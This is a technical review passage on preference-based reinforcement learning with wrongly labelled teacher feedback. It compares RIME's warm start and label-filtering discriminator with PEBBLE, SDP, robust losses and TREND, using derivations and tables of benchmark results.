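The gains of four to five percentage points on Button Press are much smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 14 to 36 points. According to the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², going from 10% to 20% errors should require about 1.8 times as many labels, so doubling the labels should have been enough to restore performance. It nearly was on Walker, where PEBBLE scored 656, compared with 749 at 10% errors. On Button Press, PEBBLE stayed at 26% instead of returning to the 93% it reached at 10% errors.

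At 30% errors, RIME reached 80% success on Button Press with the same 20,000 labels, so a lack of information in the labels cannot explain PEBBLE's failure. This suggests that the main problem is how PEBBLE uses the labels, although Cheng and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels its reward model had memorised.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with uniform noise of up to 40%. They also ran PEBBLE five times per setting, but measured returns instead of success rates on the robot-arm tasks.

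| Task (labels) | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (1,000) | 864 ± 87 | 563 ± 208 | 535 ± 281 | 127 ± 66 |
| Cheetah (1,000) | 635 ± 55 | 584 ± 74 | 466 ± 77 | 234 ± 145 |
| Quadruped (4,000) | 268 ± 93 | 175 ± 31 | 130 ± 78 | 98 ± 42 |
| Button Press (20,000) | 2,216 ± 1,061 | 1,103 ± 516 | 259 ± 143 | 237 ± 131 |
| Sweep Into (20,000) | 850 ± 934 | 217 ± 207 | 115 ± 192 | 37 ± 24 |
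| Hammer (80,000) | 2,478 ± 462 | 1,608 ± 722 | 437 ± 29 | 468 ± 25 |

With 20% and 30% errors, the Walker and Quadruped results broadly match Cheng and colleagues' runs on the same budgets. On Quadruped with 10% errors, 4,000 labels did no better here than 2,000 did in theirs, so more labels don't seem to be enough on this task either.

Wrong labels reduce performance least on Cheetah, probably because its true reward depends only on forward speed. Many labels then provide evidence about the same simple relationship, so the correct ones can outweigh the errors. On Button Press, the return halves as the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, a smaller relative drop than in Cheng and colleagues' success rates. The return includes credit for moving towards the button, while success requires pressing it, and a slightly distorted reward may be enough to teach only the approach.

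Methods that learn more from each correct label can also be more vulnerable to wrong ones, depending on the task. Cheng and colleagues compared PEBBLE with SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, averaging ten runs at each of five error rates up to 30%. Although all three improve on PEBBLE in their own tests with correct labels, PEBBLE had the highest average of the four on all six tasks. On Walker, PEBBLE scored 692, RUNE 584, Meta-Reward-Net 537 and SURF 211. SURF trains on labels generated by its own reward model, so a memorised error can produce more wrong labels on similar clips. Li and colleagues also suspect this mechanism, and SURF did worse than PEBBLE on their three locomotion tasks under uniform noise. But SURF did better than PEBBLE on Button Press at error rates up to 30%, and RUNE was about level with PEBBLE on Walker at 10% and 20%.

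When Yang and colleagues added wrong labels to their offline Quadruped tasks, the performance of FB-PbRL and a competing method dropped as the error rate approached 50%. This is closer to the prediction from the unlimited-data argument. Both methods learn from a fixed dataset, so a wrong label cannot change which behaviour they learn from next. This may partly explain why PEBBLE fails at much lower error rates, although the tasks and data also differ.

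## Does training the reward model on intrinsic rewards first help?

Wrong labels can do harm as soon as the agent stops exploring and starts training on the learned reward. When Cheng and colleagues trained agents on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk with 30% of the labels reversed, performance fell at this switch, a drop they call the transition gap. RIME's warm start is meant to narrow the gap. During exploration, the reward model learns to predict the intrinsic reward, so the reward should change less abruptly when the teacher's first labels arrive.

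In the runs that show the gap, exploration lasted 20,000 steps, about twice as long as in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments. An exploring agent isn't rewarded for walking, but it earns some true reward by accident when it stands up or moves forward, and it can lose those movements after the switch. With the warm start, the gap was smaller and the agents recovered faster.

### How a new Q-network can spoil a trained policy

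When PEBBLE switches from intrinsic rewards to the reward model, it keeps the policy but replaces the Q-network with an untrained one. The policy therefore trains at first on the new Q-network's nearly random ratings. The Q-network then learns from the reward model's outputs. In the main Walker experiments with 30% errors, the first session has 100 labels, about 30 of them wrong. Cheng and colleagues argue that a Q-network trained on a reward model learned from such labels misleads the policy and undoes what the policy learned while exploring.

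An untrained Q-network can make a trained policy worse even when no labels are wrong. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to a moderate level and paired it with an untrained Q-network, and the policy got worse as training continued. They also had the trained policy collect data for the Q-network for 100,000 steps before the policy resumed training, which they consider a stronger baseline.

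PEBBLE could do something similar by holding the policy fixed after the first labels while a new Q-network trains on the relabelled buffer. This would deal with the untrained Q-network without training the reward model on novelty. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this option in their ablation, so their results don't show how much of the gap would remain.

Accurate Q-values might not prevent all forgetting either. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) gives a two-state example in which the policy has one adjustable parameter. The policy has learned to stay in one state but must now start from the other. The parameter affects behaviour in both states, so learning in the new state changes what the agent does in the old one, and training settles on a poor policy. PEBBLE's policy is a neural network, which also shares parameters between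 states, so it could forget in the same way.

### How reward errors add up in the Q-values

Cheng and colleagues support their explanation with a bound on the error of the Q-function. Let r̂ be the learned reward and r the true one. For a fixed policy, the exact Q-functions under the two rewards satisfy

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ E[Q̂(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the next state and the policy's next action. Suppose the average size of r̂ − r is at most δ over the states and actions that the policy visits, and let Δ be the average size of Q̂ − Q over the same states and actions. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves the reward error at this step plus γ times the Q-error at the next step. If the next state and action follow the same distribution as the current ones, the averages satisfy

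Δ ≤ δ + γΔ

Substituting the inequality into itself repeatedly gives

Δ ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100δ, so an average reward error of 0.05 can produce an average Q-error of up to 5. Hu and colleagues' bound has the same form, with an extra term for the error in fitting the Q-network.

The bound is a worst case. The Q-error reaches it if every reward is 0.05 too high, but that shift doesn't change which behaviour is best when all episodes have the same length. If the errors alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 from step to step, they mostly cancel, and the Q-error is only 0.05 / 1.99 = 0.025. Errors do the most harm when they consistently favour one kind of behaviour over another, and δ alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

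The bound also applies to exact Q-functions at any point in training. It explains why a poor reward model is dangerous in general, but it doesn't cover the extra error of an untrained network, which is specific to the switch.

### The warm start, step by step

RIME adds the training of the reward model to the exploration phase.

1. **Explore.** The agent explores and trains with SAC as in PEBBLE, but on RIME's normalised intrinsic reward.
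2. **Train the reward model.** The program draws states and actions from the buffer and searches for each state's neighbours among all the states visited so far. It then trains the reward model to reduce the squared error ½ (r̂(s, a) − r_norm(s))², where r_norm is the normalised intrinsic reward.
3. **Hand over.** The policy, the Q-network and the reward model all carry over to the second phase.

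Suppose a state's normalised intrinsic reward is 0.53 and the reward model predicts 0.10. The loss is ½ × 0.43² = 0.092, and training raises the prediction. If the agent later visits many similar states, a new neighbour search may lower the target to −0.20, and training then lowers the prediction. But according to RIME's pseudocode, SAC keeps using the reward stored when the agent first visited the state. The Q-network and the reward model therefore learn from slightly different measures of novelty, though the difference is probably small after only 9,000 steps.

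The warm start gives the reward model far more data than the teacher can. By the end of exploration on Walker, the reward model has a numerical target for each of about 9,000 states, while the first session at a 10% error rate supplies 50 comparisons. The targets also determine the zero point and scale of the reward, which preference labels do not.

When the first labels arrive, RIME adjusts the reward model and relabels the buffer. Since the model already predicts intrinsic rewards, many of the new rewards should be close to the old ones, so the inherited Q-network should start out roughly right. In PEBBLE, the first relabelling replaces the intrinsic rewards with outputs from a model trained only on the first labels.

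### The ablation

Cheng and colleagues tested the warm start with and without RIME's denoising discriminator, which drops or reverses labels that differ too much from the reward model's predictions. The table shows Walker returns and Button Press success rates, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button Press, 10% errors | Button Press, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
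| PEBBLE | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1% ± 10.6 | 22.0% ± 13.8 |
| With warm start | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7% ± 11.8 | 25.8% ± 16.2 |
| With discriminator | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2% ± 4.6 | 64.7% ± 26.5 |
| With both (RIME) | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9% ± 0.3 | 80.0% ± 27.7 |

On its own, the warm start raises the Walker return by 72 at a 10% error rate and by 52 at 30%, but has almost no effect on Button Press. Adding it to the discriminator raises the Walker return by 221 at a 10% error rate and by 284 at 30%, and raises Button Press success by 15 percentage points at 30%.

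The results vary so much between runs that some of these gains may be due to chance. With five runs per method, the standard error of a difference is √((s₁² + s₂²) / 5), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For Walker with the discriminator, the gain of 284 at 30% errors is 2.7 standard errors (of 105 each), and the gain at 10% errors is 2.5. Both narrowly exceed the roughly 2.3 standard errors needed for significance at the usual 5% level with so few runs, but they are the largest of the eight comparisons in the table. The gains from the warm start alone are at most about one standard error, as is the 15-point gain on Button Press.

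The evidence that the warm start helps the discriminator on Walker is fairly good, but the evidence that it helps PEBBLE by itself is weak. Cheng and colleagues say the warm start works because it narrows the transition gap and because it gives the discriminator better predictions for judging the first labels. The ablation fits the second reason better, since a smoother transition should help plain PEBBLE too. However, the final return is a poor measure of the transition, because an agent may recover from an early drop or lose an early advantage as more wrong labels arrive.

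There is some evidence that the warm start helps even when no labels are wrong. With an error-free teacher, RIME reached 959 ± 3 on Walker, against 877 ± 44 for PEBBLE. The discriminator had no wrong labels to remove, so the warm start probably accounts for much of the difference. RIME's lead on Quadruped (678 ± 33 against 620 ± 194) is too small to be clear, and both methods reached 100% on Button Press.

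The effect may be larger on Walker because it has only a twentieth as many labels as Button Press, so a good initial reward model can help more. Another possible reason is that seeking unfamiliar states prepares the agent better for walking than for pressing a button.

### Can novelty mislead the reward model?

Novelty may have little to do with what the teacher wants. On a task such as standing still, the warm start could teach the reward model nearly the opposite of the right reward.

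The initial preferences can also be strong. If the warm-started model gives one 50-step clip an average reward 0.1 higher than another because its states are less familiar, the sums differ by 5. The model then predicts a 0.993 probability that the teacher will prefer the less familiar clip. If the teacher correctly chooses the other clip, the label affects training about twice as much as it would if the model had predicted even odds. That helps correct the mistake, but the reward difference also has to change by more. Worse, the discriminator may classify the correct label as an error because it contradicts such a confident prediction.

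Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a reward model's initial rewards can greatly affect how well an agent performs. They trained PEBBLE agents to cross a small grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Before any feedback, a reward model with random parameters already gives some squares higher rewards than others. When these initial rewards happened to favour the goal, the agent did significantly better than when they favoured other squares. An intrinsic reward might look good in this particular test, since squares far from the start are both less familiar and closer to the goal.

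*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) used demonstrations to form an initial estimate of the reward before learning from preferences. In three simulated environments, one demonstration and 10 preference queries did as well as 20 to 35 queries alone. But adding more demonstrations, of lower quality, made the estimate more confident and moved it further from the true reward, which could slow the later learning. Pre-training on thousands of intrinsic rewards may carry the same risk if novelty conflicts with the task.

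Cheng and colleagues' results show no such harm. The largest drop from the warm start in their ablation is 0.4 percentage points, on Button Press, which is well within the variation between runs. But all their tasks require the robot to move, and a direct test would need a task that penalises unfamiliar states.

The inherited Q-network raises a similar concern, because it estimates future novelty. *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation* (2023) reuses values learned on a standing task when training a walker to run, assuming the two tasks are related. It gives the old values a weight of 0.5 and lowers this by 0.1 every million steps until it reaches zero. RIME has no such schedule, so it relies on relabelling and further training to replace the old values.

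Inheriting networks can hurt performance even when the task stays the same. In one of Uchendu and colleagues' experiments, an earlier policy guided a simulated robot through the first part of a maze, and a second policy learned to finish the route. The second policy and its value networks started either as copies of the earlier agent's networks or fresh. On a medium-sized maze, after the earlier agent had trained on 100,000 recorded transitions, the copies scored 22 and the fresh networks 87, averaged over 20 runs. With a million transitions, the scores were 92 and 91. The copies were a poor starting point when the earlier agent had learned from too little data, and RIME's networks are pre-trained on only 9,000 steps of exploration.

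### Starting from a constant or a low reward

Verma and Kambhampati propose removing the initial differences between states. After exploration, they train the reward model to give every visited state the same non-zero reward, 0.4 in one example. Any two segments of equal length then have the same total reward, so the model starts with no preference between them. On a 7 × 7 grid, over three runs, this method got better returns than four standard ways of setting the initial parameters. Its returns also varied less than with any of the four except setting every parameter to zero, which performed poorly. The method also beat a standard initialisation on a 15 × 15 grid. Verma and Kambhampati did not test it on robots or with wrong labels.

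*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) provides stronger evidence for a related idea. Its method, SDP, collects 50,000 transitions from a random policy and labels each with the environment's lowest possible reward, which is zero on these benchmarks. SDP trains the reward model on these labels with a squared-error loss and adds the transitions to the agent's replay buffer. The agent then acts and trains for a while before the teacher sees any clips, so that the first questions concern newer behaviour.

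They added SDP to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on nine tasks, with an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per setting. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never significantly worsened either. The table gives some of the final results for PEBBLE, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task (labels) | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
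|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (100) | 174 ± 100 | 490 ± 50 |
| Cheetah-run (200) | 583 ± 68 | 705 ± 102 |
| Quadruped-walk (500) | 350 ± 229 | 753 ± 105 |
| Hammer (7,500) | 10% ± 14 | 66% ± 21 |
| Drawer Open (1,000) | 4% ± 7 | 36% ± 25 |
| Window Open (200) | 34% ± 37 | 54% ± 26 |

The comparison may overstate the gain. To make it fair, Muslimani and Taylor also gave the random transitions to the agent and reward model in the plain methods. This probably added many random clips to the pool from which PEBBLE draws its questions, whereas SDP keeps them out. PEBBLE's return of 174 on Walker-walk is less than half the 389 that Hu and colleagues obtained with the same number of labels.

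SDP also improved on PEBBLE with human teachers. Sixteen people, most of them with a background in AI, compared clips of a pendulum or of a pole on a cart, with 40 or 48 queries per run. On each task, SDP was significantly better in final performance or learning speed. This is evidence that the method can work with ordinary human judgements, but it does not show how well SDP works at a known rate of wrong labels.

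Several control experiments help to explain why SDP works. Setting all the reward model's parameters to zero, which also makes it output zero everywhere, performed much worse than training it to output zero. Training it to output zero on 50,000 random lists of numbers worked less well than training it on real transitions. SDP failed when the transitions came from a fully trained agent, because it trained the reward model to give good behaviour zero reward.

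On Cheetah and the robot-arm tasks, Muslimani and Taylor also gave the lowest reward to transitions from state-entropy exploration. RIME gives the most novel of such transitions a high reward, yet both methods reportedly improve results. Some of the benefit may come from training the reward model on real states and actions before the first labels, whatever the targets. To test whether novelty itself contributes anything, one could pre-train RIME's reward model on either intrinsic rewards or a constant target, keeping the noisy teacher and everything else the same.

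Training can also start from an existing reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct such a function, and tests this in a gridworld as the simulated teacher becomes less consistent. A slight increase in noise had no effect, but performance fell at a noise level where the teacher's accuracy on a pair it had labelled correctly 90% of the time dropped to 75%. Starting from an existing reward function therefore does not remove the need for reliable labels.

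*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses a vision-language model as the teacher, still starts with state-entropy exploration and does not train the reward model until that phase ends.

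## How are wrong labels detected and corrected during training?

While the reward model trains, RIME compares each stored label from the teacher with the model's own prediction. It trains the model on labels that roughly agree with the prediction, leaves out labels that contradict it, and reverses labels that contradict it very strongly. Cheng and colleagues call this rule the denoising discriminator. It doesn't require repeated answers from the teacher or an estimate of the error rate. Its weakness is that the reward model used to check the labels has learned from those same labels.

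### Small losses and correct labels

A neural network tends to learn the patterns that many examples share before it memorises the exceptions. This is the basis for the small-loss principle that, partway through training, a label with a small loss is probably correct and one with a large loss is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose most labels favour clips of a robot standing over clips of it lying down. After some training, the model gives the standing clip a probability of 0.9 of being preferred. A correct label then has a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.105, and a reversed one has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.303. After many more passes through the data, the model may fit the reversed label too, so its loss will no longer stand out.

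Cheng and colleagues point out that the principle is harder to apply here than in ordinary classification because the labels are few and the agent's behaviour changes from one session to the next. A correct label can also have a large loss if it concerns a movement the model has never seen.

### The theorem behind the threshold

RIME measures disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the label and the model's prediction. For a label that picks one clip, this is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's choice. For a tie, it is the cross-entropy loss minus 0.693, so it is zero when the model predicts even odds.

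The theorem assumes that the model's loss on a correct label is never more than some number ρ. Take a pair in which A is the better clip. The assumption says that −log P(A) ≤ ρ, so

P(A) ≥ e^(−ρ) and P(B) ≤ 1 − e^(−ρ)

If the teacher wrongly picks B, the divergence is −log P(B), which is therefore at least

−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

The approximation is close when ρ is small. Cheng and colleagues show that the same bound holds when the two clips are truly equal and the teacher picks one anyway.

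If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ = 0.5, every reversed label has a loss of at least 0.93, so any cut-off between these values separates them. The gap closes at ρ = log 2 ≈ 0.693. Above that value, the two ranges overlap, and the theorem no longer guarantees that any cut-off will separate them.

If ρ is below 0.693, the model already gives the better clip a probability above 0.5 in every pair. The theorem therefore gives a way to find wrong labels once the model ranks the clips correctly, but it doesn't show that training on noisy labels produces such a model. The bound also fails for any pair whose wrong label the model has memorised, because P(B) is then high.

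### How RIME sets the threshold

In practice, nobody knows which labels are correct, so the program takes ρ from the labels it used in the previous update and sets it to the largest divergence among them. The threshold is

τ = −log ρ + αρ + β × (standard deviation of the divergences)

Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.5, the value in the theorem. The last term makes the filter more tolerant when the divergences vary widely, which they expect to happen when the agent reaches unfamiliar behaviour. Its weight β starts at 3 and falls steadily to 1, over roughly the first third of the reward model's training on Walker.

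Suppose ρ = 0.5 and the uncertainty term adds 0.3. The threshold is then 0.693 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 1.24. Since e^(−1.24) = 0.29, the program keeps any label to which the model gives a probability above 0.29. It reverses a label when the divergence exceeds 3 log 10 = 6.91, which happens when the model gives that label a probability below 0.001.

| Model's probability for the teacher's choice | Divergence | What the program does |
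|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Keeps the label |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | Keeps the label |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | Leaves the label out of this update |
| 0.0005 | 7.60 | Reverses the label |

The program drops a label when the model's predicted rewards for the rejected clip sum to over 0.90 more than those for the chosen clip, and reverses it when the gap exceeds 6.91. Over a 50-step clip, a gap of 6.91 averages 0.14 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1, so small differences across many steps can add up to a reversal.

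The threshold rises as ρ falls. With the same uncertainty term, it increases from 0.80 at ρ = 1 to 2.65 at ρ = 0.1, so the probability a label must exceed to be kept drops from 0.45 to 0.07. The reasoning is that a model that fits the correct labels closely would give a reversed label a very large loss, so a moderate loss is no longer a sign that the label is wrong.

In the first session, there is no previous update from which to take ρ, so the program sets it to infinity. The term αρ then outgrows log ρ, the threshold is infinite too, and every label passes. Once the model has trained on these labels, ρ has a finite value and the program can start to filter. (The limit for reversal is fixed and applies from the start. Taken literally, the published pseudocode would train on a label beyond that limit twice in the first session, once as given and once reversed.)

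RIME also filters out few new labels at the start of later sessions. It chooses pairs on which its reward models disagree, and for many of these the average predicted probability will be close to 0.5. At 0.5, the divergence is 0.69 whichever clip the teacher picks, so correct and wrong labels both pass a threshold of 1.24. The filter can separate them only after training on similar pairs has moved the prediction.

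### Results with random errors

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) on six tasks. The Mistake teacher reversed labels at five error rates up to 30%, and each method had ten runs per setting. The table shows results averaged over the five error rates: returns for the first three tasks and success rates for the other three.

| Task | RIME | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
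|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 838 ± 133 | 692 ± 193 | 211 | 584 | 537 |
| Cheetah | 602 ± 96 | 605 ± 127 | 341 | 424 | 539 |
| Quadruped | 416 ± 181 | 209 ± 107 | 126 | 153 | 140 |
| Button Press | 86% ± 23 | 50% ± 30 | 43% | 27% | 43% |
| Sweep Into | 52% ± 43 | 19% ± 30 | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Hammer | 42% ± 42 | 26% ± 32 | 11% | 12% | 6% |

RIME does best on five tasks and ties with PEBBLE on Cheetah. They probably tie because Cheetah's reward is simple enough for correct labels to outweigh wrong ones even without a filter. The standard deviations are large partly because they combine the variation between runs with the effect of the error rate.

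The averages don't show that the teacher gave more labels at higher error rates. On most tasks, the label budget doubled once the error rate reached 20%, for example from 500 to 1,000 on Walker and from 10,000 to 20,000 on Button Press. On Hammer, it rose from 20,000 to 40,000 at 20% errors and to 80,000 at 30%. Every method got the same budget, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show how each method performs when errors increase and the number of labels stays the same.

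A separate test with five runs per setting kept the number of labels fixed. Each cell gives RIME's result and then PEBBLE's.

| Task (labels) | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500) | 909 / 749 | 806 / 490 | 493 / 230 |
| Quadruped (2,000) | 484 / 292 | 400 / 171 | 117 / 125 |
| Button Press (10,000) | 99.9% / 93.1% | 92.2% / 21.6% | 38.8% / 17.8% |
| Hammer (20,000) | 46.5% / 36.6% | 41.2% / 20.0% | 1.8% / 15.7% |

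When 20% of the labels are wrong, RIME is far ahead on Walker, Quadruped and Button Press. At 30%, it no longer leads on Quadruped, and on Hammer it succeeds in 1.8% of attempts while PEBBLE succeeds in 15.7%. The Hammer difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is borderline with five runs, but it suggests that filtering can hurt performance when there are too few labels for the task.

RIME's filter helps it gain much more from extra labels than PEBBLE does. On Hammer, with 80,000 labels and 30% of them wrong, RIME reached 58.5%, while PEBBLE stayed low at 8.6%. On Quadruped, doubling the number of labels to 4,000 raised RIME's return from 117 to 301 and PEBBLE's from 125 to 165. RIME also beat PEBBLE with half as many labels in five of six comparisons on Walker, Quadruped and Button Press.

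The filter also does little harm to performance when all the labels are correct, as they are with the Equal and Skip teachers. With those teachers, RIME did about as well as PEBBLE or better on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Hammer.

Cheng and colleagues then raised the error rate until RIME failed, again with five runs per setting. With 1,000 labels on Walker, RIME's return was 647 at 35% errors, 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. On Cheetah, it was 404 at 35% and 247 at 40%. They considered RIME to have failed at 45% on Walker and 40% on Cheetah.

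On Walker at 45% errors, using ten times as many labels (10,000) raised RIME's return to only 313. RIME scored 217 with the same number of labels at 50% errors, where the labels contain no information, so most of the 313 probably reflects what an agent can earn without learning anything from the teacher. The number of labels needed should grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, although this is only a rough guide for RIME. By that estimate, going from 30% to 45% errors requires 16 times as many labels, so it isn't surprising that ten times as many were too few.

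### Dropping, reversing and the moving threshold

To see which rule matters, Cheng and colleagues removed each in turn while keeping the warm start. All results are averages of five runs.

| Rules used | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button Press, 10% errors | Button Press, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Reversing only | 886 | 492 | 89.8% | 35.1% |
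| Dropping only | 842 | 693 | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

When 30% of labels are wrong, dropping suspicious labels gives most of the gain on Walker. On Button Press, adding label reversal raises the success rate by 29 percentage points, but this difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, given standard deviations of 30 and 28.

A large benefit from reversing labels would also be hard to explain. The program reverses a label only when the model already gives the opposite answer a probability above 0.999. The derivative of the loss for the reversed label is then below 0.001, so the label has almost no effect on the model at first. It could still prevent later updates from moving the prediction away. Cheng and colleagues give a related explanation, that reversed labels make the model's predictions more confident, but greater confidence would help only when the reversal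 was right.

They also replaced the moving threshold with fixed ones, at 30% errors.

| Threshold | Probability a label needs | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 98 | 36.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 179 | 64.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 256 | 58.0% |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 468 | 49.0% |
| 1.3 | 0.27 | 325 | 56.6% |
| Moving | varies | 741 | 80.0% |

On Walker, four of the five fixed thresholds do worse than PEBBLE, which has no filter and scores 431. RIME's threshold settles at 0.97 on this task, between two fixed values that scored 256 and 468, so its final value cannot explain RIME's success. RIME's early tolerance probably explains it, because a strict filter in the first sessions discards labels before the model's predictions are reliable enough to identify the wrong ones. On Button Press, every fixed threshold beats PEBBLE's 22%, and the best is within a standard error of RIME's moving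 threshold.

RIME performed worse on Walker without the uncertainty term, and also when the term used the disagreement between reward models instead of the spread of the divergences. Disagreement jumped at every session with the teacher, and the filter then let through too many new labels. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME is sensitive to the weight of the uncertainty term. They tested these settings on Walker at 30% errors and then used the best or nearly the best values throughout, so the results for Walker at that error rate may be slightly inflated.

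### When the filter confirms the model's mistakes

A filter that relies on the model's predictions can preserve the model's errors. Suppose a few wrong labels have taught the model that kicking while lying down beats standing, with a probability of 0.8. If the teacher now correctly prefers a standing clip, the divergence is −log 0.2 = 1.61. With a threshold of 1.24, the program drops this label. If the teacher wrongly prefers the kicking clip, the divergence is 0.22 and the program keeps the label. Training then pushes the probability further above 0.8, so the next correct label has an even larger divergence.

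A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose the model ranks a share q of all pairs correctly, label errors strike independently at rate ε, and the program keeps exactly the labels that agree with the model. It keeps a correct label on q(1 − ε) of the pairs and a wrong one on (1 − q)ε of them, so the error rate among the kept labels is

(1 − q)ε / [(1 − q)ε + q(1 − ε)]

With 30% of the labels wrong, the results are as follows.

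| Pairs the model ranks correctly | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 39% |

The filter improves the data if the model is right more than half the time, and makes it worse otherwise. On a hard task with too few labels, the model could be near or below that point, which may have happened on Hammer with 20,000 labels. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many of the dropped labels were wrong, so their results cannot confirm this.

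Even a small share of wrong labels is a problem if every label kept agrees with the model, because no label can then directly correct the model's ranking. RIME comes close to this on Button Press, where the threshold settles at 0.71, so it keeps only labels to which the model gives a probability above 0.49. On Walker, the final probability cutoff is 0.38, so RIME still keeps labels that mildly contradict the model.

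Several features of RIME work against the loop. RIME keeps the dropped labels and tests them again later, so a label can return if the model's prediction changes. New sessions add labels for pairs where the model's prediction is still uncertain. The warm start helps RIME assess the first labels.

### Losses that limit the influence of a wrong label

A less drastic approach keeps every label but changes how much each one can affect the model. Under the cross-entropy loss, a label's weight in training is 1 − p, where p is again the probability the model gives to the teacher's choice, so labels that contradict the model get the most weight.

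The mean absolute error (MAE) replaces −log p with 1 − p. The weight becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at both p = 0.95 and p = 0.05. Correct and reversed labels on the same pair then count equally, so the more common label determines which way training moves P. With an error rate below 50%, P moves towards 1, whereas under cross-entropy it stops at 1 − ε. However, a correct label has little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

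The t-CE loss is a compromise. The logarithm can be written as an infinite sum:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Using only the first term gives MAE, and using all of them gives cross-entropy. Cheng and colleagues used the first four, which limits the loss on any label to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. The table compares the weights when the model gives the better clip a probability of 0.95. Label smoothing uses the targets 0.95 and 0.05, as in B-Pref.

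| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing | 0 | 0.90 |
| t-CE with four terms | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| MAE | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Cheng and colleagues added each of these losses to PEBBLE. They also tried adaptive denoising training (ADT), which drops a preset share of the labels with the largest losses at each iteration. On the locomotion tasks, that share rises from zero to 30% over 100 iterations. The table gives the results when 30% of the labels are wrong.

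| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22% ± 14 | 9% ± 5 |
| With label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 28% ± 21 | 4% ± 2 |
| With t-CE | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36% ± 35 | 20% ± 31 |
| With MAE | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71% ± 31 | 18% ± 27 |
| With ADT | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74% ± 21 | 38% ± 26 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80% ± 28 | 59% ± 42 |

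Label smoothing does not help, as expected from its weights. MAE and t-CE help on most tasks. ADT and RIME, which remove some labels entirely, do best, and they perform almost equally well on Quadruped and Button Press.

RIME's lead over ADT could come from its warm start rather than from a better threshold. Without the warm start, RIME's discriminator scored 457 on Walker and 65% on Button Press, both lower than ADT but within the variation between runs. ADT also had an advantage because its maximum share of 30% matched the true error rate, which a user normally wouldn't know. The strongest argument for RIME's threshold is therefore that it adapts without needing the error rate. It is still unclear whether it also identifies wrong labels more accurately.

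### Three models that select for one another

A single network that has memorised a wrong label will keep selecting it for training because its loss is small. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by using three reward models that select training data for each other. PEBBLE's three networks, by contrast, all train on the same labels.

In each batch, every model selects the 60% of labels on which its own loss is smallest. Model 1 passes its selection to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Each model then trains only on the labels it receives. The models start with different random parameters and see the data in different orders, which keeps them from making identical mistakes.

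Suppose model 1 has memorised a wrong label. It trains on the labels that model 3 selected, so the wrong label drops out of its training unless model 3 has memorised it too. This exchange keeps model 1 from reinforcing its own error, but model 1 still passes the wrong label to model 2. The exchange works only as long as the networks' errors differ. They differ less when many labels are wrong in the same way, as they are under the feature-dependent noise that Li and colleagues study.

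TREND also replaces the exploration phase with demonstrations. The policy first learns to imitate one expert demonstration on Button Press, two on Drawer Open or three on Hammer. Imitation continues in the second phase. Half of each batch comes from the demonstrations at first, falling to a quarter over 50,000 steps, and the policy's loss combines SAC's with the error in imitating the expert:

loss = SAC loss + 4 × imitation loss

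The demonstrations guide the policy independently of the reward model, so a bad reward does less damage, but they don't correct any labels.

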